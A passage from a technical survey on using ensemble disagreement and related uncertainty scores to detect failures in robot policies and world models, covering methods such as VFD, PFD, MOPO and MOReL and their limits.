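Here $z_t$ is the current reading, $\mu_0$ is its usual level in successful rollouts, and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. With $\mu_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.25$, a single reading of 3 raises the total from 0 to 1.75, and later readings of 1 reduce it by 0.25 each. Four consecutive readings of 2 raise it from 0 to 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm would go off at the fourth of these readings but not at the isolated spike. A successful rollout no longer builds up a high total just because it is long.

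## Comparing the answers of several copies of the policy

Drawing more samples from one policy cannot reveal the network's own mistakes, but a second policy, trained separately, may make different ones. Both policies should learn the same behaviour where the demonstrations make clear what to do, but elsewhere chance events in training, such as the order of the data, determine what each policy does. Disagreement between the policies therefore suggests epistemic uncertainty.

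Suppose two copies control the robot that picks up the mug. If each copy sends half its samples left and half right, the pooled samples have 1 bit of entropy, and so do the samples from each copy alone. If one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, the pooled samples still have 1 bit, but each copy alone has zero. The quantity that separates the two cases is

$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m],$$

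where $p_m$ is the action distribution of copy $m$, $M$ is the number of copies and $H$ is entropy. This is the entropy counterpart of the variance split given earlier. It equals 0 in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Sampling from a single copy gives only $H[p_m]$, which is high in the first case and zero in the second. Still, both grasps might work in the second case too. The disagreement only shows that the data left the choice open.

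### Deciding when a learner may act

Researchers used this idea in imitation learning before VLAs existed. DAgger, an older training algorithm, lets a partly trained policy (the novice) control the robot some of the time, while an expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot reaches. The novice learns to recover from its own mistakes by training on these corrections, but it can steer the robot into danger while it is in control.

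*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses ten small networks as the novice policy and averages their outputs to get its action. The novice acts only if the variance between the networks is low (the "doubt rule") and the average is close to the expert's action (the "discrepancy rule"). On a simulated pendulum, the discrepancy rule alone let the novice act in scattered states where it matched the expert by chance. The doubt rule kept it near states in its training data.

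The safety argument assumes that experts stay away from danger, so unfamiliar states are probably closer to failure. This is reasonable for a car whose driver stays away from cliff edges, but less so for a robot arm handling a cup in a new colour. ThriftyDAgger (2021) uses estimates of both risk and novelty to decide whether to request human help, and keeps the amount of help within a set limit.

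Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each state. This assumption fails for VLAs, which learn from many people with different habits. Two copies that have learned exactly the same thing would still often disagree about how to grasp a mug if each sampled its grasp at random, just as two samples from one policy often differ.

### Velocity-field disagreement

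One solution for flow-matching policies is to compare the copies during denoising instead of comparing their final actions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, call their score velocity-field disagreement, or VFD. (Römer also led the work on FIPER.) They prove that for two copies with exact velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, and under some smoothness conditions,

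$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\Vert\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_1(A^\tau,\tau) - v_2(A^\tau,\tau)\rVert^2\right] d\tau.$$

The left side is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On the right, $A^\tau$ is a partly denoised action on the first copy's path. VFD averages this quantity over all pairs of copies to get an approximate upper bound on $I$.

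In practice, the computation has four steps:

1. Draw starting noise and let one copy denoise it as usual.
2. At each partly denoised action along the way, compute the velocity that every other copy would give.
3. Square the differences and weight them by $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 1 halfway through and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$.
4. Average over the denoising steps and a small batch of starting noises.

In the mug example, two copies that have both learned the left and right grasps have the same velocity at every point, so VFD is zero even though each copy samples both grasps. If one copy has learned only a grasp at +1 and the other only a grasp at +0.4, their velocities halfway through denoising differ by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ at every point, which adds $1.2^2 = 1.44$ to VFD at that step.

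Training several VLAs from scratch would take too many resources, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained model several times on the same data, shuffled differently each time. Most of their experiments use only two copies. They first tested whether VFD, computed from the first camera images of a task, was higher on tasks where the policy often failed. On LIBERO-10, the rank correlation between VFD and failure rate was 0.71 for SmolVLA (a small VLA), 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM (a larger policy that also learns to predict future images). The best alternative measure reached 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27. For FastWAM, the correlation for action-chunk entropy was −0.29, so the policy tended to succeed more often on tasks with higher entropy.

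They then used VFD to detect failures during rollouts, with thresholds set from 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task. The tests covered the simulated T-block task, LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting or layouts, and three real-robot tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. VFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best baseline, a detector of unfamiliar observations. The main gain was fewer false alarms, as VFD raised no alarm in 81 percent of successful rollouts, compared with 58 and 54 percent for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. VFD's advantage was much smaller on a score that also rewards early alarms, at 0.60 against 0.58 for one of the baselines.

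The second copy takes training time, memory and time per action. Fine-tuning another SmolVLA for 4,000 steps took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and this has to happen again whenever the policy changes. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of the six-billion-parameter FastWAM would need another 12 GB of memory. On the real robot, SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, and VFD added the following:

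| Models compared | Denoising steps compared | Chunks per decision | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two trained copies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One copy and a noisy version of it | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

These times are low because the monitor follows only the acting policy's denoising path, which the robot has to compute anyway. Each extra copy takes about 25 milliseconds to run its vision-language model on the new images, and about 14 milliseconds per denoising step to compute its velocities for eight chunks. Comparing fewer steps and fewer chunks loses little accuracy. Going from two copies to four raises accuracy by 0.05 but nearly triples the extra time.

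Römer and colleagues also use VFD to choose which new demonstrations to collect, in a procedure called SAVE. In each round, SAVE averages each task's VFD over its possible starting scenes. It then picks tasks at random, giving tasks with higher averages a greater chance, and selects the most uncertain starting scene of each one for a new demonstration. The random choice prevents SAVE from spending the whole round on one task. After 150 demonstrations on the real robot, the policy succeeded in 47 percent of attempts, compared with 39 percent for the best alternative selection method. In simulation with SmolVLA, SAVE needed half as many new demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate.

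### Perturbing the weights of one policy

The last row of the table suggests that a second trained copy may not be necessary. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the copies by adding random noise to a pretrained VLA's weights. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

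$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}}\, A^{(k)} \big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top,$$

where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow random matrices with 64 columns each. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but takes much less memory to store. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the two narrow matrices hold about 262,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

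PFD uses the original policy and four perturbed versions of it, which stay fixed for the whole rollout. At every decision, all five start from the same noise and output an action chunk. The score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over time steps and action dimensions and then over the last five decisions. The robot always executes the original policy's actions.

Using the same starting noise removes most of the random variation between samples, but perhaps not all. If the noise in the mug example starts almost exactly between the left and right grasps, a tiny change in the weights could switch the action from one grasp to the other. PFD would then report a large disagreement between models that have learned nearly the same thing. VFD is less affected because it compares velocities at the same point.

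Lee and Har tested PFD with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO tasks by moving the objects, changing their appearance or changing the surroundings. They used 12 suites with 500 rollouts each. They also fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. Two of the baselines measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal representations are. One uses their distance from clusters of familiar representations, and the other uses random network distillation, as FIPER does.

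| Method | Average AUROC, 12 suites | Average balanced accuracy, 12 suites | AUROC on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Variance of samples from one policy | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 |
| PFD | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 |

Sampling gives the most controlled comparison with PFD, since both methods measure variance over five action chunks and differ only in what varies. PFD had the higher AUROC on all 12 suites. The largest gain was on the object tasks with moved objects, where sampling scored 0.484, slightly worse than chance, and PFD scored 0.640. That suite also accounts for most of PFD's average lead over action-chunk entropy, which had the higher AUROC on six of the 12 suites. Without that suite, the averages are 0.886 for PFD and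 0.880 for entropy.

Sampling raised its correct alarms earlier than PFD, on average after 49 percent of the rollout compared with 56 percent. These averages cover different suites, because Lee and Har left out a method's result on any suite where it missed too many failures or raised too many false alarms. On the ten suites included for both methods, the averages were 49 and 57 percent, and sampling was earlier on eight.

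PFD needs no training, but an engineer must choose the noise strength. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.1 for π0.5 on the real robot and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA. On the real robot, raising the strength to 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40. Lee and Har chose the real-robot value using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, so in practice the method required some recorded failures. PFD also runs the policy five times per decision, though two versions were enough for an average AUROC of 0.852 on LIBERO-PRO.

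### Measuring data coverage without copies

If disagreement matters because it reveals missing data, an engineer could measure the missing data directly. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is more certain about an input when it is close to known examples. They run the policy once on its training demonstrations and store its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each observation inside the network. For a new observation with embedding $z$, the uncertainty is

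$$u(z) = 1 - k_z^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_z.$$

Here $k_z$ contains the similarities between $z$ and each stored embedding, $K$ contains the similarities among the stored embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The similarity of two embeddings a distance $d$ apart is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is a length scale, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. With a single stored embedding and $\lambda = 0.01$, the uncertainty is 0.01 at the stored point, 0.64 at a distance of $\ell$ and above 0.999 at $3\ell$. The matrix in the formula prevents near-duplicate embeddings from counting as independent evidence.

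Keller and colleagues built two such add-ons for SmolVLA, which they call kernel-variance heads. The backbone head reads the output of the vision-language model, which the policy computes anyway. The decoder head reads a late state of the part that generates actions, so it must rerun most of the denoising steps.

On LIBERO-10, the rank correlation between uncertainty and failure rate was 0.77 for the backbone head and 0.75 for both the decoder head and VFD with two copies. When SAVE used the backbone head to choose demonstrations, the policy ended with a success rate of 65.7 percent, compared with 61.9 percent with VFD and 54.7 percent with random selection. Römer and colleagues had first reported 67.1 percent with VFD. Three training runs per method are too few to rank the backbone head above VFD, but the backbone head clearly needed much less computation. It added about one GPU-minute per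 round, while VFD added 44, most of it to fine-tune the second copy. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes with the backbone head and 39 minutes with VFD.

A high correlation with failure rate may show only that a score separates familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. In the same experiments, Keller and colleagues added a score that only counts how many demonstrations of each task the policy has trained on. Its correlation was 0.82, at least as high as that of any uncertainty score. At the start, the policy had seen three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of attempts on those and almost never on the others, so any score that separated the two groups would do well. The uncertainty scores were much worse at predicting which starting scenes within a task would lead to failure. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the AUROC for this was 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57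 for the backbone head and 0.55 for VFD. This is partly because identical starting scenes often led to different outcomes, which no score based on the first images can predict.

The demonstration count may also explain why sampling from one policy does so much better than chance on LIBERO-PRO. Before the policy had seen any demonstrations of the seven new tasks, its actions were more spread out on them, and action-chunk entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. After ten rounds, that correlation had fallen to 0.21, while the correlation for VFD was still 0.82. The spread of a policy's actions can therefore indicate missing data when the policy has seen no demonstrations of a task, but it is a poor indicator once the policy has seen a few.

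### When the copies agree

Copies trained on the same data can agree on a mistake, so a low disagreement score doesn't show that the action is right. Copies fine-tuned from one base model also share its pretraining and the robot's camera.

In tests that resemble the grasp 3 cm to the side of the mug, Keller and colleagues altered the robot's inputs and measured how well each score separated altered observations from normal ones. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, VFD and the decoder head both had an AUROC of 0.62, and the backbone head was at chance. When the camera moved by 2 cm and 3 degrees during a rollout, VFD had an AUROC of 0.58 and the decoder head 0.54. Larger changes were easier to detect. VFD's AUROC was 0.79 when the camera had moved by 4 cm and 6 degrees before the rollout started, and nearly 1 when the wrist camera's image was black.

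Disagreement between copies is also a weaker sign of failure in familiar situations. VFD's T-block test used scenes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, but the policy had trained on only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80 percent of rollouts. VFD's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on this test, compared with 0.79 on the altered LIBERO tasks. The copies probably agreed during many of the T-block failures.

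Evidence is mixed on whether perturbed copies agree even more than separately trained ones. They might, because they stay close to one trained solution and cannot show what a different training run would have learned. In the comparison above, a noisy version of the policy was almost as useful as a second trained copy, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 against 0.70. When Römer and colleagues perturbed only the part of the network that generates actions, accuracy was at most 0.62. They also drew a second model from a statistical approximation around the trained weights of the last layer. Its scores tracked failure rates much less well than those from two trained copies, and fitting it took about five hours instead of 30 minutes. It therefore seems to matter a great deal where the noise enters the network. Separate training has limits too, since Keller and colleagues cite evidence that ensemble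 members often converge to similar functions.

The kernel-variance head misses a different kind of error because its formula contains no actions. If every demonstration of a task showed the same bad grasp, the head would output low uncertainty in that scene. It would do the same if the demonstrations were good but the policy had failed to learn from them.

A high score can also be a false alarm. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of a head that reads only the wrist camera, but did not measurably reduce success. On LIBERO-PRO's spatial tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 97.8 percent of rollouts when the objects' appearance was changed. PFD's AUROC of 0.947 on that suite looks excellent, but it rests on only 11 failures in 500 rollouts. Even a false alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about 24 false alarms, more than twice the number of failures.

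## Using disagreement between world models as a warning

Each world model in an ensemble predicts the next state from the same current state and candidate action, whereas a policy only chooses an action. As with policies, high disagreement suggests a lack of relevant training data, which is a reason to distrust the prediction. Low disagreement doesn't mean that the action is good, because the models may all predict that the robot will drop the mug.

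A one-step ensemble compares predictions for a single action. To judge a whole plan, an engineer feeds the ensemble's predictions back into it step by step, which gives an imagined rollout with a disagreement reading at each step. The engineer can subtract these readings from the plan's reward, end the rollout when a reading is too high, or reject plans whose total or highest reading is too high. Some safety filters also treat high disagreement as a kind of failure the robot must avoid.

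### Three methods from 2020

These verdicts come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without letting it practise on the robot. To keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

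They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error, a policy's penalised return inside the model is at most its real return. The amount by which the model overstates a policy's return equals the sum, over the imagined steps, of the difference in value between the predicted and true next states, with later steps counting for less. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, no state can be worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty therefore covers the worst case when $\lambda = \gamma\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $\lambda = 99$, so an estimated error of 0.01 would cancel 99% of the largest possible reward.

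No one has an estimate $u$ that is certain to exceed the error, so the working algorithm uses a heuristic. Each network in MOPO's ensemble outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and $u$ is the largest of these standard deviations. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this as an aleatoric measure. It isn't disagreement in the strict sense, because it ignores how far apart the networks' means are. If one network predicts that a cup will slide 10 cm and another predicts 30 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, $u$ is only 1 cm, although the predictions are 20 cm apart.

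*MOReL* (2020) does use disagreement. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, it measures the distance between every pair of predictions and labels the state and action "unknown" if

$$\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert > \text{threshold},$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. An unknown step sends the imagined rollout into an artificial state called HALT, which carries a large negative reward and has no exit.

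Suppose an imagined rollout has four steps with a reward of 1 each and uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 2$, MOPO's rewards are 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.8, so the rollout still earns 1.8. MOReL, with a threshold of 0.5, would end the rollout at the third step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

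Both methods assume that the model works on a compact description of the robot, such as its joint angles and velocities. LOMPO, the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020), extends the idea to camera images. It trains one encoder, which turns images into latent states, and several models that predict the next latent state. The models need a shared encoder because two separately trained encoders could represent the same scene by different numbers, which would make the distance between their predictions meaningless. The reward has MOPO's form, with $u$ measuring how far the latent predictions differ in their means and variances. The drawback of sharing an encoder is that if it drops a detail, none of the models can use that detail.

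COMBO, a 2021 successor to MOPO, avoids explicit uncertainty estimates on the grounds that they can be unreliable for deep networks. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared several ensemble measures inside MOPO. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, summarises their result as showing that the penalties in use track the true model error inconsistently. A penalty can also be too cautious. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the recorded data contain it.

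### Errors that all the models share

Suppose a robot is about to push a cup. The cup stood on a smooth table in every recorded push, but now it stands on a rubber mat of the same colour and will not move. Five models predict that it will slide 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5 and 31 cm. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.7 cm, although their average is wrong by 30 cm.

For any ensemble of $M$ models and a true value $y$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

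$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average prediction. For the cup, the left side is 900.5 cm². The error of the average accounts for 900 cm² of this and the disagreement for 0.5 cm², or 0.06 percent. The disagreement doesn't involve $y$, so an engineer can compute it before the push, but it contains no information about the other 900 cm². MOReL's measure, the distance between the two most extreme predictions, would be 2 cm, so a threshold of 5 cm would classify the push as known.

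Adding models would not help, because 500 networks trained on the same pushes would also predict about 30 cm. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs from model to model. Disagreement can also be high when the average prediction is good. If two models predict 10 cm too much and two others predict 10 cm too little, the errors cancel in the average.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), following earlier work by Abbas and colleagues, points out that besides random events and too little data, error can arise because the model may be unable to represent what is going on. Disagreement does not measure this source of error. If the camera cannot tell the rubber mat from the table, for example, even many pushes on mats would only teach the models to predict a mixture of sliding and sticking. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both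 the policy and the world model that is supposed to check it, when the two share representations and data.

### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

The cup example concerns a single step. In a long imagined rollout, disagreement can fail even if it detects the first error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the world model of Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms that train policies on imagined rollouts from camera images.

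They used four simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and in the other three, a cheetah-like figure, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward. For each task they trained Dreamer with five random seeds, for a million steps each, and added five one-step predictors of the next latent state. They measured uncertainty by how much these predictors disagreed. From the states that each trained system visited, they chose the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.

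They then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each starting point using only the model's own predictions, and another ten in which the model received a new camera image at every step. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder that converts latent states into body positions, replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

With new images at every step, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the large initial errors from unfamiliar starts shrank. In imagination, without new images, the errors grew from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not. It stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon fell to the same low level while the predicted body positions drifted further from the truth.

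This can happen because a one-step ensemble evaluates each step from the imagined state, which may no longer match the robot's real state. For example, when the walker trips, the model may predict that it regains its balance and continues with a normal stride, because the training data contained thousands of normal strides and few falls. All five predictors then agree, correctly, on what follows a normal stride, even though the real walker has fallen.

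Berger and colleagues call this an attractor effect and plotted latent rollouts in two dimensions to look for it. The rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the paths that ordinary rollouts follow. An ensemble that predicted joint positions and velocities directly instead became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high. They describe these plots as observations, not definitive findings.

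The numerical result is stronger evidence, though part of the fall in disagreement would have happened anyway. Berger and colleagues picked the unfamiliar starts because their readings were extreme, so later readings would tend to be less extreme even without an attractor. This selection effect cannot explain why the error kept growing, or why disagreement also did not reflect the growing error from familiar starts. A poor decoder is also an unlikely explanation, since the positions were accurate when the model received new images.

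Dreamer also predicted higher rewards for its imagined rollouts than the same actions earned in the simulator. Imagined rollouts seem to drift toward the states that a well-functioning policy visits, so the model tends to predict success where disagreement is low. MOPO's penalty would then shrink where the predicted reward is too high. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how such models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot remove it.

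### Ordinary actions and random actions

A planner has to compare actions that the robot may never have tried. To test whether disagreement is informative for such actions, Vakalis used the simulated cheetah and five separately trained predictors from a family called PreJEPA. All five predict how the image features produced by the same frozen network will change after an action. Vakalis compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in their predicted features.

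The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.027 (95 percent interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random. A follow-up experiment changed the starting situation and the later actions separately, in 16 combinations. Disagreement became less informative as either one moved away from what the policy normally does.

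Among the random actions, the correlation was near zero, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying the worse predictions. A planner that proposes ten unusual plans and executes the one with the lowest disagreement might therefore get no lower prediction error than one that picks at random. Disagreement may still have been higher for random actions than for ordinary ones, which would help distinguish the two.

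An obvious remedy is to add a measure of how far the situation lies from the training data. Vakalis averaged such a distance with disagreement, and within the PreJEPA family this raised the rank correlation by 0.024. Applied without further tuning to two other kinds of world model, the same formula did slightly worse than disagreement alone:

| Models tested | Disagreement | Distance from training data | Average of both |
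|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three training runs | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel, three training runs | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

These tests included both familiar and unfamiliar situations, so part of each correlation may come from telling the two apart. Vakalis recommends using disagreement alone by default and retesting any correction on each new family of models.

The correlations also depend on what counts as an error. In another experiment, Vakalis briefly changed the cheetah's motor commands and measured the effect on its torso speed five steps later. The three LeWorldModel versions predicted this effect worse than a model that always predicts no effect. Overall, their predicted features still changed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, where 1 is a perfect match. Only the small part of the change that represents speed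 was wrong, by being 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A disagreement score that ranks feature errors well could therefore miss the errors that matter for the task. The three versions were trained separately but still failed in the same way, as in the cup example.

Not every model failed in this way. None of the five PreJEPA predictors did significantly worse than predicting no effect, and only one of three LeWorldModel versions did so on a second task, spinning an object with a finger. However, accurate reward predictions do not rule out the failure. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, the policy's return fell as errors in task-related quantities grew, while the error in predicted reward stayed small and almost constant. This comparison covers five related models on one task, so it shows that reward predictions can stay accurate while errors in task-related quantities grow, but not how often this happens.

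### Ranking errors without measuring them

When disagreement is used as a penalty or an error bar, its size has to be right, as well as the order in which it ranks predictions. Singh examined both in RWM-U, the system from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). RWM-U uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. Its world model predicts the joint readings of a four-legged robot, using five output heads on one shared recurrent network. The penalty is the standard deviation of the heads' mean predictions. Singh tested the released model on ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking, containing 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

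Disagreement ranked errors well over the first 100 steps, or two seconds, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error. Errors grow during an imagined rollout, so a count of the steps would also correlate positively with error, but disagreement did better than the count at every horizon from eight steps on. Singh also compared disagreement with the size of the model's predicted movement, which needs no ensemble. Disagreement did better on shorter stretches, but on whole stretches the test planned in advance was inconclusive.

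RWM-U's disagreement was too small compared with its prediction errors at every horizon. If errors follow a bell curve and the standard deviation is correct, 68 percent of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. With the disagreement as the standard deviation, only 16 percent did at one step and 4.6 percent at 100 steps. To reach 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

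The shortfall grows because the released code averages the five heads' predictions after each step and continues all five from that average. Suppose three models predict that a robot walks 9, 10 and 11 cm per step. If all of them restart from the average each time, their predictions after ten steps are 99, 100 and 101 cm, as close together as after one step. If each continues from its own prediction, the predictions are 90, 100 and 110 cm.

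Singh changed the code so that each head continued from its own predictions, which raised the share within one standard deviation from 4.6 to 33 percent at 100 steps. To see how much the shared network mattered, Singh also rebuilt the model from the published description and trained versions with shared and separate networks, testing them on recordings they had not seen:

| Ensemble, with each member continuing from its own predictions | Within one standard deviation at 100 steps |
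|---|---|
| Released model, five heads on a shared network | 33% |
| Rebuilt model, five heads on a shared network | 42% |
| Rebuilt model, three fully separate networks | 48% |
| Correct size | 68% |

In the released model, each member shares 89 percent of its parameters with all the others, so the heads can differ only in how they map the same internal state to an output. Separate networks did better, but they also had more parameters and still disagreed too little.

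Disagreement that is 6.6 times too small can still work as a training penalty, because MOPO's penalty only has to cover the model's error over the next step, and a larger $\lambda$ can make up the difference. An engineer who wants to know how far off an imagined position may be after two seconds needs a different multiplier for every horizon. Singh fitted such multipliers on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth. They restored the 68 percent figure for the released model, but at 100 steps only 84 percent of true values lay within two standard deviations instead of 95 percent, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve. For the rebuilt models on unseen recordings, the overall figure at 100 steps was 67 percent, but the multipliers gave acceptable results in only 72 of 180 checks.

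Singh also found a flaw that would disable MOPO's original heuristic. Each RWM-U head outputs its own standard deviation $\sigma$ along with its mean $\mu$. During training, the code draws a random prediction from this distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average, this penalty is

$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the world is. The network therefore learns to output almost no uncertainty. At one step, the released model's $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than its error. RWM-U doesn't use this number in its penalty, but a system that took the largest $\sigma$ as its warning would almost never raise one.

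These results come from one robot, one gait and flat ground. Singh trained no policies, so the effect of the wrong size on a policy is unknown. It is also unknown whether the released model had been trained on the ten recordings.

The high rank correlation was measured under much easier conditions than those in *Biased Dreams*, so the two results need not contradict each other. RWM-U predicts joint readings directly instead of a latent state learned from images, and all the test actions came from recordings of ordinary walking. Vakalis also found disagreement informative under ordinary actions. The three studies support using disagreement to rank predictions close to the training data, but give little reason to trust it in long imagined rollouts from images or with unusual actions.

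### Prediction error after the robot has moved

After the robot acts, an engineer can compare the predicted state with the observed one. This can reveal errors that all the models share. In the cup example, although the models agreed, the next camera image shows the cup still in its place, a prediction error of 30 cm. The comparison requires only one model, but it cannot help choose between plans, and the warning comes too late if the push has already knocked something over.

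*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a failure monitor, both based on a single world model, so neither measures ensemble disagreement. The model is a small network with about 570,000 trainable parameters that works on images compressed by NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos Tokenizer. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every element of the next latent state. One version of the monitor uses the average standard deviation as its score, which is available before the next images arrive, and the other uses the prediction error once they have arrived.

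The robot had two arms and worked with cables in a data centre while a technician steered it remotely. Ward and colleagues trained the model only on successful recordings and set the alarm thresholds with conformal prediction. They tested it on seven other successes and nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and averaged the results over 32 random splits of the successful recordings:

| Score | Successes classified correctly | Failures classified correctly | All recordings |
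|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the predicted standard deviation is more reliable, and suggest that a prediction can be close to the truth by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. But the overall difference is 4.1 percentage points, less than the 6.25 points that each of the 16 test recordings accounts for. The experiment shows that both scores can work with a small model, but the test set is too small to rank them. It also gives no direct evidence of how an ensemble would have compared.

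One of the recorded failures shows the limits of a reading taken at a single moment. The predicted standard deviation rose while the grippers still held the cable, giving useful early warning that the robot would drop it. But it also rose during three grasp attempts that the operator broke off without any failure. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the standard deviation returned to normal, although the task had failed.

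Prediction error can also miss failures. It stays low when a robot smoothly puts a cup on the wrong shelf, because that behaviour is predictable. If the comparison is between latent states, as in this monitor, it also misses anything the encoder leaves out. But random events, such as a bouncing ball, cause a large error even when the model is as good as it can be.

### Five samples from one model

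Some systems measure a spread that looks like ensemble disagreement but comes from a single model. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Intercepting the Future*, introduced AHEAD, which helps a VLA catch or grasp moving objects. A small world model predicts what the VLA's image features will be a few steps later, and the VLA acts on these predicted features instead of the current ones. To decide how far ahead to predict, AHEAD draws five samples at every step and computes their variance,

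$$u = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert z^{(j)} - \bar z\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the relevant parts of the image. Here $z^{(j)}$ is a sampled latent state and $\bar z$ is the mean of the five. The prediction stops when the variance exceeds the 90th percentile of its values on the training data, or after ten steps. On average it stops after three to five.

All five samples come from the same flow-matching network with different starting noise, so their variance doesn't measure ensemble disagreement. It estimates the spread of a single model's predictions, which mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. That suits AHEAD's purpose, because a ball about to hit a peg could go either way, and predicting far beyond the collision would be pointless however much data the model had. But if the model wasn't trained on heavy balls and confidently predicts the wrong path for one, the five samples will agree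 and their variance won't reveal the error.

On the physical robot, AHEAD caught 19 of 30 balls from a launcher, while every baseline caught none. This result reflects the whole system, including its tracking of speed and acceleration, so it doesn't show how well the variance predicts the world model's error. Measuring real disagreement would require several separately trained copies of the world model. AHEAD adds only 4.9 million parameters to a VLA with seven billion, so five copies would take up little extra memory, though they would add training time and computation at every step.

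### Using disagreement in practice

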